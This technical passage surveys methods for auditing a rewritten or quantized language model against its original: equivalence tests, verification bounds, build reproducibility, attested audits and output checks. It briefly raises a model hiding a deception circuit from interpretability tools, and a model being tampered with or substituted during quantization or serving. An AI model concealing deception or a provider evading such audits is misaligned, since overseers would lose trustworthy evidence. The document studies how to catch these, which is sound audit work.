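The margin reflects a judgement about how much difference matters, and an auditor who chooses it after seeing the results can always find one that gives a pass. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which compares eight language models, sets its margin at 5 points in advance and also reports the results for 3 and 7. Readers who think 5 points is too generous can check whether the conclusion still holds at 3.

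A model that passes may still answer many items differently from the original, because the test limits only the net difference. The two models that tied on 198 questions had a churn of 34%. A separate limit on churn solves this problem. In the example with 2,000 items, 240 count towards churn, and the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval for churn is 13.2%, so an auditor who had declared a limit of 15% could report that the rewritten model meets it.

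### How many items the test needs

Give each item a score of +1 if only the rewritten model is right, −1 if only the original is right, and 0 otherwise. If the models are equally accurate overall, these scores average zero and their variance is equal to the churn p. Singh's formula for the number of items is

n = ((1.645 + 0.842)·√p / m)².

The 1.645 keeps the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence at 5%, and the 0.842 is meant to give two models with the same accuracy an 80% chance of passing. For a churn of 0.12 and a margin of 0.02, the expression in the outer brackets is about 43.07, and squaring it gives 1,855 items.

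When the models' true accuracies are equal, 1,855 items give them only about a 60% chance of passing both one-sided tests, not 80%, because the value 0.842 is right for a single test. Replacing it with 1.282 gives an 80% chance of passing both and raises the requirement to about 2,570 items.

The auditor needs even more items if the models really differ in accuracy. If the rewritten model is 1 point less accurate, only 1 point of a 2-point margin is left, and the auditor needs about 7,420 items. Narrowing the margin from 2 points to 1 also quadruples the number of items, because that number is inversely proportional to the square of the margin.

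The next table gives Singh's counts for a margin of 2 points on three tests. An 80% chance of passing requires counts about 1.4 times as large. GPQA has very hard science questions, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects.

| Test | Typical churn | Items needed when both models answer the same items | Items needed when each model has its own sample |
|---|---|---|---|
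| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | 7,233 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | 2,671 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | 7,727 |
| All tests in the collection | 12.0% | 1,855 | 7,722 |

GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs only about a third as many items, because the models' results on it change less. Using the same items for both models saves a lot of work, since items that both get right or both get wrong add nothing to the variance. The saving disappears if the analysis treats the two sets of results as unrelated samples.

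Both models also have to be scored with the same software. Singh found that changing the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's text raised one model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same text. That increase is larger than any effect of compression in the study.

### Disagreements too rare to appear in a sample

Suppose the two models agree on every one of 3,000 independently drawn inputs. If they really disagree on a share r of inputs, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n draws is

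(1 − r)ⁿ.

If the two models disagree on 0.1% of inputs, the probability that 3,000 independently sampled inputs all match is about 0.05. So 3,000 matches are still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a disagreement rate of about 0.1%. At that rate, the models would disagree on about a million of every billion user queries.

The upper limit on the event rate after n samples without an event is about 3/n, so lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million samples. Medical researchers call this formula the rule of three and use it when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns that finding no events doesn't show that a treatment is free of the effect.

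*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. The sample size is then the subgroup's own, so if only 60 of the 3,000 inputs are in Russian, perfect agreement still allows a disagreement rate of up to 5% on Russian text. The samples must also be independent, because 3,000 tokens from ten documents contain much less information than 3,000 separate prompts.

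Interpretability studies often use far smaller samples. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* checked its replacement models on 50 prompts for each stage of the task and each model size. Even if two models agreed on all 50 prompts, their true disagreement rate could still be about 6%.

Some methods estimate rare events with fewer samples. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, calculate how likely each query is to produce a particular bad behaviour, even if the behaviour never appears in the test. The highest probability they observe rises predictably as they add queries, which lets them forecast behaviour for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes an unsafe version of the model, samples harmful answers from it, and corrects for how much more likely that version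 is to give them. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the real model to give an answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a case.

Both methods estimate how often a single model misbehaves. An auditor could apply them to the original and the rewritten model and compare the rates. But the rates could be equal even if different queries trigger the misbehaviour in each model.

### Agreement that holds only on familiar inputs

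All these calculations describe the source from which the test items came. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, studied what happens when the inputs change. They trained small transformers on strings of properly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and nesting up to 10 levels deep. At a closing bracket, the model has to predict the right type, so it must find the most recent bracket that is still open. The researchers scored only closing brackets at least 10 positions away from their partners, and used three kinds of test string:

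- **Seen structures** have a pattern of opening and closing that occurred in training, but with different bracket types. For example, "([])" and "{()}" have the same pattern.
- **Unseen structures** have a new pattern but no deeper nesting than the training strings.
- **Unseen depths** have deeper nesting than any training string.

The original models were perfect on familiar strings, almost perfect on unseen structures, and about 75% accurate on unseen depths.

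Friedman and colleagues then simplified the attention head in the second layer, which finds the matching bracket. They recorded its 32-dimensional query and key vectors on 1,000 training strings, kept the directions that carried the most signal, and discarded the rest. With four dimensions left, the simplified models made the same prediction as the originals on nearly 100% of seen structures. On unseen structures, which the originals still handled almost perfectly, the simplified models often made different predictions. Grouping the vectors into clusters and replacing each one with the centre of its cluster produced a similar gap between seen and unseen structures.

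The errors suggest that the simplified models kept the strong signal for whether the depth is odd or even, which was usually enough on familiar strings, but lost some of the weaker signals for the exact depth. Matching brackets are always separated by an even number of positions, and the simplified models still tended to attend to positions an even number away from the correct bracket.

A simplified model can also do better than the original. In another experiment, the researchers made the attention head put all its weight on the highest-scoring position instead of spreading it over several. This change doesn't depend on any sample of data. The simplified model closely matched the original on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. An auditor who studied only the simplified model would overestimate how well the original handles deep nesting.

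The researchers repeated the work on somewhat larger models that complete computer code one character at a time. The models had four layers with four attention heads each and were trained only on Java. The researchers simplified one head at a time and, where the original model had predicted correctly, counted how often the simplified model made the same prediction. Agreement was higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but showed no clear drop on Java code with deeper nesting. Simplifying a head that helps the model repeat names used earlier in the code had the biggest effect. When they cut its queries and keys from 64 dimensions to 16, agreement on repeated words fell to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages.

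Fitting the simplification on a wider range of inputs might narrow these gaps. Friedman and colleagues warn that it may not close them, because a feature can matter for unusual inputs and still carry too little signal for the simplification to preserve it. They studied only small models and simplified one component at a time, and they expect that simplifying a whole circuit could have larger effects.

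Later work has found related gaps in larger models, although it doesn't repeat the bracket experiment. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on prompts that list objects in boxes and then ask what one box contains. A circuit found on questions about the first object reproduced 93% of the full model's preference for the right answer on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth.

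In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on educational web pages. The autoencoder recovered 72% of the variance on general text, 57% on chemistry and 46% on Russian. Replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions gave a loss of 4.72 on Russian text. Adding a second, small autoencoder trained on the first one's errors reduced the loss to 2.06, so more than half of the original loss came from the first autoencoder rather than from the difficulty of Russian. The gap between general text and Russian was much smaller for a public autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B, which recovered 67% and 66% of the variance respectively.

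Gaps like these are a particular problem for negative findings. Barez and colleagues ask whether a model has passed a safety test if researchers find no deception circuit in its readable replacement. If the researchers fitted the replacement on text without deception, the circuit could be missing for that reason alone.

### Searching for inputs on which the models differ

Random samples can also miss disagreements very close to ordinary inputs. Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 32-bit numbers and made a 16-bit copy. The two versions gave the same answer on all 10,000 test images. The researchers then used fuzzing, a method from software testing:

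1. Start with a pool of test images.
2. Pick one and change its pixels slightly at random.
3. Run the changed image through the 32-bit model. If its internal values are unlike any seen so far, add the image to the pool.
4. Record the image if the two versions classify it differently, then return to step 2.

The search found disagreements near 70% of the images the researchers tried, using changes small enough that nearly all the images still clearly showed the same digit. Random changes produced none in the same number of attempts. By the rule of three, the 10,000 matches limit the disagreement rate on ordinary digits to about 0.03%. These results are consistent because the altered images are not a random sample of ordinary digits.

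*Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021) describes DFLARE, a search tool specifically for comparing a compressed image classifier with its original. According to the paper, DFLARE's results help distinguish compressed models that have nearly the same accuracy.

Everyday prompts may not reveal a known difference between two language models. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares pairs of closely related models on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. One model had a hidden assumption that rarely showed in its answers to these prompts. Prompts written to bring out a suspected difference are therefore a useful addition to a random sample.

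### A test plan for a rewritten language model

Suppose an auditor has built a replacement model for a company's customer-service chatbot. Before the main test, the auditor writes down the margin, the highest acceptable churn and the kinds of input to include. The auditor estimates churn from a pilot with a few hundred items and uses the formula to calculate the sample size. The main test uses fresh items and covers four kinds of input.

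| Inputs | How to choose them | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | At random from real use, with one item per conversation | The net difference with its 90% interval, churn, and the share of answers that differ |
| Shifted | A separate set for each condition missing from the data used to build the replacement, such as another language or much longer messages | The same figures for each set |
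| High-stakes | Requests that the audit's conclusions are about, such as ones the chatbot should refuse | Every disagreement, or the limit of 3/n if there are none |
| Adversarial | An automated search that starts from ordinary and high-stakes items | The disagreements and the number of attempts, but no rate |

Each set needs its own disagreement rate because a combined rate can hide frequent disagreement on a small set. If the models disagree on 1% of 1,900 ordinary messages and on 40% of 100 messages in Russian, the combined rate is only about 3%.

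A correct answer can be worded in many ways, so the auditor also has to decide in advance which answers count as the same. Comparing the two models' most likely next tokens avoids this problem, but it is weak evidence of whether two long answers have the same meaning.

When the search finds a disagreement, the auditor can retrain the replacement on it. The replacement may match the original on that input without matching it on similar ones, so the next round needs a new search and new test items. If the search finds nothing, disagreements may still exist nearby. Ruling them out across a region of inputs requires a proof. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) derives bounds of this kind for readable replacements of language-model components.

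## Proving bounds on the difference between the two models

To bound the difference between two models over a whole region of inputs, an auditor usually feeds the same input x to both and subtracts the outputs:

d(x) = f(x) − g(x),

where f is the original model and g is the rewritten one. The two models and the subtraction form a single larger network, the difference network. The auditor then runs a verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's output over a whole region, and tries to prove that d(x) always stays between −ε and ε.

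### Tracking the difference between paired neurons

The small network from earlier computes h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and y = h1 + 2·h2. Replacing the 2 with 1.9 lowers the output by at most 0.4 when both inputs lie between 0 and 4.

A verifier that examines the models separately finds outputs between 0 and 12 for the original and between 0 and 11.6 for the rewritten model. From these ranges alone, the difference could be anywhere from −11.6 to 12, because the ranges don't account for both models receiving the same input.

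The difference network includes that fact, but a simple verifier loses it for h2. The verifier can cancel the two copies of h1, which is always on for these inputs. But h2 can be on or off, so the verifier replaces each copy with its range, 0 to 4, and treats the copies as independent. It can therefore prove only that 2·h2 − 1.9·h2′ lies between −7.6 and 8.

Differential verification pairs each neuron with its counterpart and carries the difference forward:

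w·h − w′·h′ = (w − w′)·h + w′·(h − h′).

Both copies of h2 receive the same input, so h − h′ is 0 and only 0.1·h2 remains. This gives the correct range of 0 to 0.4. In deeper networks the paired neurons can differ, but ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the verifier can bound their difference through every layer. If the final bounds are too loose, it splits the region and repeats the analysis on each part, where fewer neurons switch on or off.

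Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) introduced this method in *ReluDiff*. As a basic test, they checked whether verifiers could prove that a network gives the same outputs as itself. ReluDiff did so in less than a second, while an older verifier ran for several hours without finishing. In 842 tests on pairs of networks, ReluDiff proved 745 of the bounds, and no other tool proved more than 413.

Pairing works best when the two networks have the same layout and similar weights. In *SimCert*, Li, Song and Li (2026) treat each neuron deleted from a pruned network as one that always outputs zero. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends the method to pairs in which one network has a polynomial activation function.

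Retraining makes these bounds harder to prove. In *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) found that ReluDiff was fast when the weights had changed by about 0.00009 on average, but ran out of time on the tighter bounds when retraining had changed them by about 0.48.

A distilled student may have no neurons that correspond to the teacher's. For such pairs, Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues send whole sets of inputs through one network and then the other, and keep track of which outputs come from the same input. They proved a bound of 0.05 on the difference over limited regions of inputs for two small students, in under two minutes each.

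### How large the networks can be

The same paper proves that deciding whether the outputs of two ReLU networks stay within ε of each other is coNP-complete. An auditor can confirm a counterexample by running both networks on it once, but every known method for proving that no counterexample exists can take exponentially longer as the networks grow. Teuber and colleagues later proved that deciding whether two classifiers always choose the same class is also coNP-complete.

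*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that checking whether one network's output stays below a limit is coNP-hard, even when the network has only one hidden layer and one output.

These results concern the worst case, and many practical problems are easier. VeryDiff, a tool that Teuber and colleagues released in 2024, was run with a limit of two minutes per case. For pruned aircraft collision-avoidance networks with about 300 neurons and five inputs, it proved or disproved the bound in 303 of 306 cases. For a digit classifier with 200 neurons but 784 inputs, it did so in 414 of 701 cases.

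*SimCert* compares pruned copies of an image classifier with the original, which has five layers of 2,048 neurons and is one of the larger networks in this work. After 10% pruning, the tool from *NeuroDiff* (2020) could prove that the two models' outputs differed by at most 0.1, as long as only 30 chosen pixels changed, each by at most 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. By comparison, the smallest GPT-2 has 36,864 MLP neurons as well as attention heads.

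Networks of this kind are still the standard test cases. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study the closely related problem of comparing one network's outputs on two nearby inputs. They test their method on networks for aircraft, handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs.

An auditor can prove a bound over a larger region by allowing it to fail on a small part of that region. SimCert's own method proves that the difference stays within ε on at least 99.99% of a region, and it raised the limit on the pixel changes from 0.30 to 0.35. The percentage refers to the region's volume, so the inputs that users send could still fall in the remaining 0.01%.

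For classifiers, the auditor can limit the claim of agreement to inputs on which the original model is confident, as Teuber and colleagues propose. If the original gives its top class a probability of at least 0.9, that class's score is at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, above every other score. The two models must then choose the same class if no score differs between them by more than 1.09. With this restriction, the auditor can prove agreement over much larger regions than small neighbourhoods of single images.

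The same reasoning works for a whole test set. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* counts the images on which the pruned model's margin exceeds twice the error bound. The original model is provably robust on at least that many images.

### How errors grow from layer to layer

If a network is too large to verify at once, an auditor could try to bound each layer's error separately and combine the bounds. This requires each layer's Lipschitz constant, a number L such that moving the layer's input by a distance r moves its output by at most L·r.

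Let eᵢ be the distance between the two models' internal values after i layers. The next layer of the rewritten model receives an input that is off by eᵢ, which it can turn into an error of at most Lᵢ·eᵢ. It also differs from the original layer by up to εᵢ even on the same input. Together,

eᵢ₊₁ ≤ Lᵢ·eᵢ + εᵢ.

The error starts at zero, because both models receive the same input. Each layer's own error is then multiplied by the constants of all the layers after it.

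Suppose every layer has an error of 0.01 and a Lipschitz constant of 2. After three layers, the first layer's error has doubled twice to 0.04, the second's has doubled once to 0.02, and the third's is still 0.01, for a bound of 0.07. After 24 layers, the bound is 0.01·(2²⁴ − 1), or about 168,000. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, the bound after 24 layers would be 0.24.

The actual error is usually much smaller than the bound, which assumes that every layer amplifies the incoming error as much as it can. But without more information about the layers, the auditor can't prove a tighter bound.

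### BlockCert's certificates for transformer blocks

Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, proves this accumulation rule in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The rest of the project concerns evidence that other people can check. BlockCert copies a transformer block, meaning an attention step and its MLP, into a plain format that a short program can run. It then compares the copy with the original block on a set of prompts and writes a certificate, which lists:

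- the model, the block and the prompts
- the largest and average errors in the copy's output
- the share of tokens on which the error is below a small threshold, such as 0.01
- the share of the model's loss that comes from tokens whose loss barely changes when the copy replaces the block
- SHA-256 hashes of the files, which are short codes that change if anyone alters a file

In most of the experiments, a block passed if the two shares were at least 94% and 90%. Anyone with the files can run a checking program that recomputes the hashes and errors, so readers don't have to rely on the auditor's figures.

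Andric tested this on TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters and 22 blocks. After replacing every block with its copy, Andric ran both versions on ten prompts, which included code, poetry and legal text. Their perplexities were both about 253.16 and differed by about 0.00006.

This close match is unsurprising because the copies contain the original weights. Andric didn't prune or simplify anything, so the new version is no easier to understand. The experiment shows that the certificates work, but it doesn't show that they would prove a close match for a rewrite that made the model easier to understand.

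The measured errors also cover only the 251 tokens in the test prompts. The theorem requires a bound on each block's error for every possible input, which the certificates can't provide.

Even with such limits, the theorem would be of little practical use here. Andric calculated upper limits on the Lipschitz constants of five of the blocks, and these limits ranged from about 160,000 to 600,000. If the other blocks are similar, the bound on the final error is more than 10¹⁰⁰, while the largest error Andric observed was 2.13.

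In another of Andric's experiments, scaling one MLP's output down to a third changed that block's output by up to 4.26. After the remaining six blocks, the change was up to 42.23, about ten times as large, which suggests how quickly errors grow in practice.

### Bounds for sparse autoencoders and transcoders

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff bound the errors of sparse autoencoders and transcoders one layer at a time. They do this for five language models with 124 million to 2.6 billion parameters.

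For each sentence, they pick a target word and reword the rest by swapping in synonyms or having a language model rephrase the sentence. They run every version through the original model and record the internal vector at the target word. The region for the proof is the smallest box containing all these vectors.

They first searched each box for the point where the 20 most active features differed most from those for the original sentence. They measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists of 20 with 10 features in common score 10/30, or 0.33. The table shows the average over all layers.

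| Model | Autoencoder, one synonym | Autoencoder, rephrased | Transcoder, one synonym | Transcoder, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 | – | – |

These figures probably overstate how much a real paraphrase changes the features, because a box also contains points that no sentence produces. For a sentence asking how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment, the search removed all four biology features from the top eight in Gemma 2 2B, but it chose a point in the box rather than finding a new wording.

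To measure faithfulness, Ladner and Althoff define a replacement as δ-equivalent to the original layer if no coordinate of its output is off by more than δ anywhere in the box. For a transcoder TC, this means

|MLP(h) − TC(h)| ≤ δ in every coordinate, for every h in the box.

For an autoencoder, the difference is between h and its reconstruction. The verifier proves an upper bound on the smallest valid δ, and a search for points where the difference is large gives a lower bound.

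Verifying a single layer takes much less computation than verifying a whole network. A transcoder has only one nonlinear step, between two weight matrices, and the verifier can merge these into one small matrix. Verification took a median of about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop, and the method also worked for an autoencoder with 131,072 features.

In GPT-2, the autoencoder for layer 1 had a proven δ below 1. Both limits rise in later layers, so the replacements do become less accurate there. But the measure isn't scaled by the size of the residual stream, so part of the increase could come from larger values in those layers.

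Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the range of errors that the verifier calculates. The proven bound became about 90% tighter, and the number of active features per input fell from 74 to 14, but the autoencoder reconstructed ordinary sentences slightly less well. The improved bound was still loose. Its median was about 50, even though the median box let each coordinate move by at most 0.7 from its centre.

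The verifier can also prove that a feature stays among the 20 most active throughout the box by showing that fewer than 20 other features can reach its lowest value there. After retraining, only two or three of the top 20 features passed this test. The others may also stay in the top 20, but the auditor has no guarantee.

Some of this instability comes from the original model, which changed its next-token prediction on 21% of the minor paraphrases. A faithful replacement should show different features when the original computes something different, so low overlap alone doesn't mean the replacement is unfaithful.

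The bounds don't yet extend to a whole model. Ladner and Althoff propose proving that every possible output of one block fits inside the box for the next block, which would avoid multiplying Lipschitz constants. They haven't achieved this so far. At layer 6 of GPT-2, for example, the box is about five times too small. For now, such a bound supports claims about one layer on inputs close to the tested sentences.

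### Rounding error in rewrites that are exact on paper

The algebra behind an exact rewrite holds for numbers with unlimited digits, but computers round the result of almost every step. A 32-bit number has about seven significant digits, and the 16-bit formats common in language models have about three.

Reordering neurons doesn't change a network's output in exact arithmetic, but it can when the computer rounds. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds neuron contributions of 1,000, 4 and 4. In that order, 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and adding the last 4 again gives 1,000. If the auditor reorders the neurons so that the two small contributions come first, the sum is 8, then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010, so the two outputs differ by 10.

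Computers store numbers in binary, so doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones normally causes no rounding, while using a factor of 3 usually causes some. An auditor who rescales neurons should therefore use powers of 2.

Splitting a weight into large parts that nearly cancel can increase rounding error. With results rounded to three significant digits and an input of 1.23, a weight of 4 gives 4.92. If the auditor splits the weight into 104 and −100, the parts give 128 and −123, which add up to 5.

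Later layers can amplify rounding errors, just as they can amplify other errors. In the five TinyLlama blocks for which Andric gives details, the copies had the same weights as the originals, but their outputs differed slightly, with a maximum error per block of between 0.002 and 0.041. When Andric ran the model with several copies in place, the error in the residual stream reached the 2.13 mentioned above.

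Errors of this size barely changed average perplexity, but they can still change the output on individual prompts. If two possible next tokens have nearly equal scores, rounding can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

Proofs of equivalence don't fully solve this problem. According to Teuber and colleagues, none of the available equivalence checkers comes with a sound argument about rounding. A verifier can round its own bounds outwards to be safe, but this doesn't cover the rounding that happens when the network itself runs. A verifier's calculations can also go wrong. In their 2021 work, Teuber and colleagues saw a solver return very different maximum values for the same problem, depending on the queries they had run before.

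Rounding error can also hide a mistake in the rewrite. BlockCert's average error was about 0.0000002 for GPT-2's first block but about 0.002 for TinyLlama's. Andric attributes the errors to numerical differences between the two programs, but a small programming mistake could look the same. To tell the two causes apart, an auditor can run both models with 64-bit numbers. Rounding errors should then shrink by several orders of magnitude, and a difference that stays the same size probably comes from the rewrite.

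## Checking that the deployed system is the model that was rewritten

All the comparisons so far start from the weights the auditor received. Users may be talking to something else, because developers often quantize a model before serving it, and the serving software adds settings of its own. To reach users, a finding has to pass along this chain:

rewritten model → supplied weights → quantized file → serving software → answers

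Tests and error bounds can connect the rewritten model to the supplied weights. The auditor must also confirm that the quantized file came from those weights and that the server runs that file.

### What a file hash can confirm

Cryptographic hashes, such as the SHA-256 codes in BlockCert's certificates, are always the same for identical files, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash. If a developer publishes the hash of its weights, an auditor can confirm that the supplied file is an exact copy. The developer can also sign the hash with a secret key to show who released the file.

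A hash can't show that two different files are related. Listing the small network's neurons in the opposite order leaves its function unchanged but changes the file, and therefore the hash. The new hash is no more similar to the old one than an unrelated model's hash would be. Quantization changes the hash in the same way.

Signing both the source weights and the quantized file doesn't show that one was made from the other. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that someone who tampers with a model while quantizing it can still put a valid signature on the result. To link the two files, somebody has to repeat the conversion from the source weights and check that the result has the same hash as the published file. An auditor's own rewrite needs the same check. For a rotation, the auditor can publish the matrix and the script so that anyone with the supplied weights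 can rebuild the rewritten model.

### Missing build records for popular quantized models

Liu and Tsai checked whether outsiders could repeat the conversion for popular models. In August 2026, they took the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. GGUF is a format for running models, usually quantized ones, on one's own computer. Two repositories contained no weights, which left 198. For each one, they looked for four things:

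- the full-precision source weights
- the version of the conversion program
- the importance matrix, if the publisher used one (statistics from running the model on sample text, which guide the rounding)
- the build environment, such as the compiler, its settings and the type of processor

No repository recorded the build environment, partly because the file format has no field for it, so none met the standard. The source weights and any importance matrix were available for up to 148 of the repositories. The files may still be reproducible.

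To see what was missing, Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files, a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of each of four Qwen models. They reproduced one using only what the publisher disclosed. After adding two missing details, they reproduced seven on an x86 processor and five on an Arm processor. They never found the settings for the last file, a 4-bit one made with an older release of the conversion program.

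One missing detail was the number format of each weight matrix, since a "4-bit" file mixes several formats. The other was a compiler setting that controls how the computer rounds a·b + c. Suppose the computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 1.05 + 0.004. If it rounds after the multiplication, it gets 1.29, and adding 0.004 and rounding again still gives 1.29. If it rounds only at the end, 1.2955 becomes 1.30. Such differences can change the scale the program picks for a block of weights, and therefore the stored numbers. Turning the setting off made the files identical on both types of processor in a test of four quantization formats, and perplexity barely changed (10.750 against 10.744).

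Publishers also have to release the importance matrix itself, because naming the text used to compute it isn't enough. When Liu and Tsai recomputed a published matrix from the same text and weights, none of the 186 entries matched exactly, and using the recomputed matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 weight tensors.

### Faithful conversions that do not work

A model can pass an audit at full precision and behave differently after quantization. The quantized file therefore needs its own tests, even if somebody has traced it to the audited model.

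Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested 305 files from the official library of Ollama, a program for running models locally. Patodiya first tested each file on 15 short Python programming tasks, then ran a full set of 164 tasks on the files that failed nearly all of the first 15 even though higher-precision versions of the same model did well. Seven files, or 2.3%, did not work. Six solved none of the 164 tasks and the seventh solved six.

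Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven files from the original weights. Every weight tensor matched, so the files were exact conversions, but the publisher had quantized them without an importance matrix. Four of the five were versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. With a matrix added, three of these went from solving 0 tasks to solving between 76 and 113, while the fourth stayed at 30 or below. The library's 4-bit version of the same model solved 132.

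The recipe alone doesn't predict which files will fail, because the same conversion without an importance matrix left the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B working. The wrong comparison can also mislead an auditor. In the first version of the study, Patodiya compared the failing files with another distributor's, which were made with an importance matrix, and wrongly concluded that the conversions were defective.

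Failures this severe seem to be rare. All seven files that failed this way were 2-bit or 3-bit versions of models with at most 4 billion parameters, and none of the 66 other files that Patodiya checked failed as badly. But the tests covered only Python programming and weren't designed to find smaller changes such as churn.

The serving software can also make a model fail. Chat models need their input in a template, a fixed text format that marks where each message begins and ends. Two deepseek-coder-6.7B files came without one, so Ollama used a generic template, and the files solved 16 and 18 of the 164 tasks. With the model's own template, they solved 98 and 101. Each file's weights were the same both times, so an auditor should record the template, the system prompt and the version of the serving software along with the file's hash.

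### Rebuilding the quantized file

The most direct remedy is to make the conversion reproducible. Liu and Tsai propose the following procedure:

1. Whoever quantizes the model signs a list of everything that went into the conversion. It includes the hash of the source weights, the format of each tensor, the importance matrix, the tokenizer and chat template, and the build environment.
2. Independent rebuilders repeat the conversion from this list.
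3. They compare the hash of their result with that of the published file.
4. They publish signed results in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards.

A match proves that the file is what this conversion produces from these source weights. It doesn't prove that the source weights are safe, that the importance matrix is harmless or that the file works. It also doesn't show which file a company's server has loaded.

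Accepting near matches would be risky. Liu and Tsai found that a rebuilder who tolerates harmless rounding differences could miss scattered changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights, and that their statistical checks could miss targeted changes altogether.

Checking only part of the file saves work but is weak against small changes. If a file has N blocks of weights, someone has altered m of them and the rebuilder checks k at random, the chance of finding at least one altered block is roughly

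1 − (1 − k/N)^m.

If 10 of a million blocks are altered, the rebuilder has only about a 10% chance of finding one by checking 10,000, and has to check about 260,000 for a 95% chance. If only one block is altered, a 95% chance of finding it requires checking 95% of the file.

### Attested audits on trusted hardware

Rebuilding requires access to the weights, which many companies keep secret. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, avoid this by using a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't look into. Its chip can sign an attestation, a statement of which software and data it processed. The method has three stages:

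1. **Prepare.** The company sends its encrypted model to the sealed environment, which quantizes it and publishes an attestation with the hashes of both versions.
2. **Audit.** The company loads the quantized model and the auditor loads the test program and test data. The environment runs the test and publishes an attestation that links the hashes of all three to the result. Neither side sees the other's files.
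3. **Serve.** A sealed environment loads the model for users and stops if its hash doesn't match the earlier attestations. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit result.

If the company serves the same quantized model that the auditor tested, these attestations cover every step from the supplied weights to the answers. The preparation stage could run an auditor's rewriting script instead of a quantizer. The attestation would then prove that the script produced the rewritten model from those weights, but not that the script preserved the model's function.

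The method also lets a company serve the full model after an audit of the quantized one. Schnabl and colleagues treat that audit as a valid approximation of auditing the full model, but the attestation proves only that one model is a quantized version of the other. In their prototype, a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.4% on MMLU, while a 16-bit version outside the sealed environment scored 58.9%. The 16-bit run also used a different context size, so precision may not explain the whole gap. The rates of toxic answers were closer, at 2.4% and 2.6%. An auditor relying on this approximation still has to compare the two models, for example with an equivalence test.

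Everyone involved also has to trust the hardware's maker, which is Amazon for the prototype. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on hardware from several makers, so that each reader can choose which attestation to believe. However, a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model.

The prototype was slow and expensive, partly because it ran on ordinary processors. It produced about 2 tokens per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens per second at $0.12 per 100,000 on a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with sealed environments to cut the overhead to as little as fivefold. Models too large for a single graphics processor would still need the preparation stage.

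### Checking the answers a service gives

An auditor can also test the service from outside with model equality testing, which Patodiya mentions as related work. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and a reference model many times, because the answers vary at random, and tests whether the two sets of answers could come from the same distribution.

A clear difference shows that the service isn't running the reference model with the same settings. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, as in any test on sampled inputs. Patodiya also cites a study in which output-based checks were unreliable when a provider had substituted a quantized model or had used a different model for only some requests.

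These tests can't distinguish a model from an exact rewrite of it. If a company served a rotated copy of the audited weights, every answer would be the same apart from rounding. Claims about the model's answers would still hold, but a claim about coordinate 7 of the residual stream might not.

IMMACULATE, a system by Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, adds evidence from inside the service:

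1. The provider publishes a commitment, a kind of hash that fixes which full-precision model it claims to run without revealing the weights.
2. While answering each request, the server records the scores from which it chose each token and sends the user a commitment to them.
3. The auditor sends requests that look like any other user's. After receiving an answer, the auditor asks for proof.
4. The provider runs the committed model at full precision on the same request, forcing it to choose the same tokens. It then proves how far the recorded scores were from the full-precision ones.
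5. The auditor flags the answer if too many tokens show a large distance.

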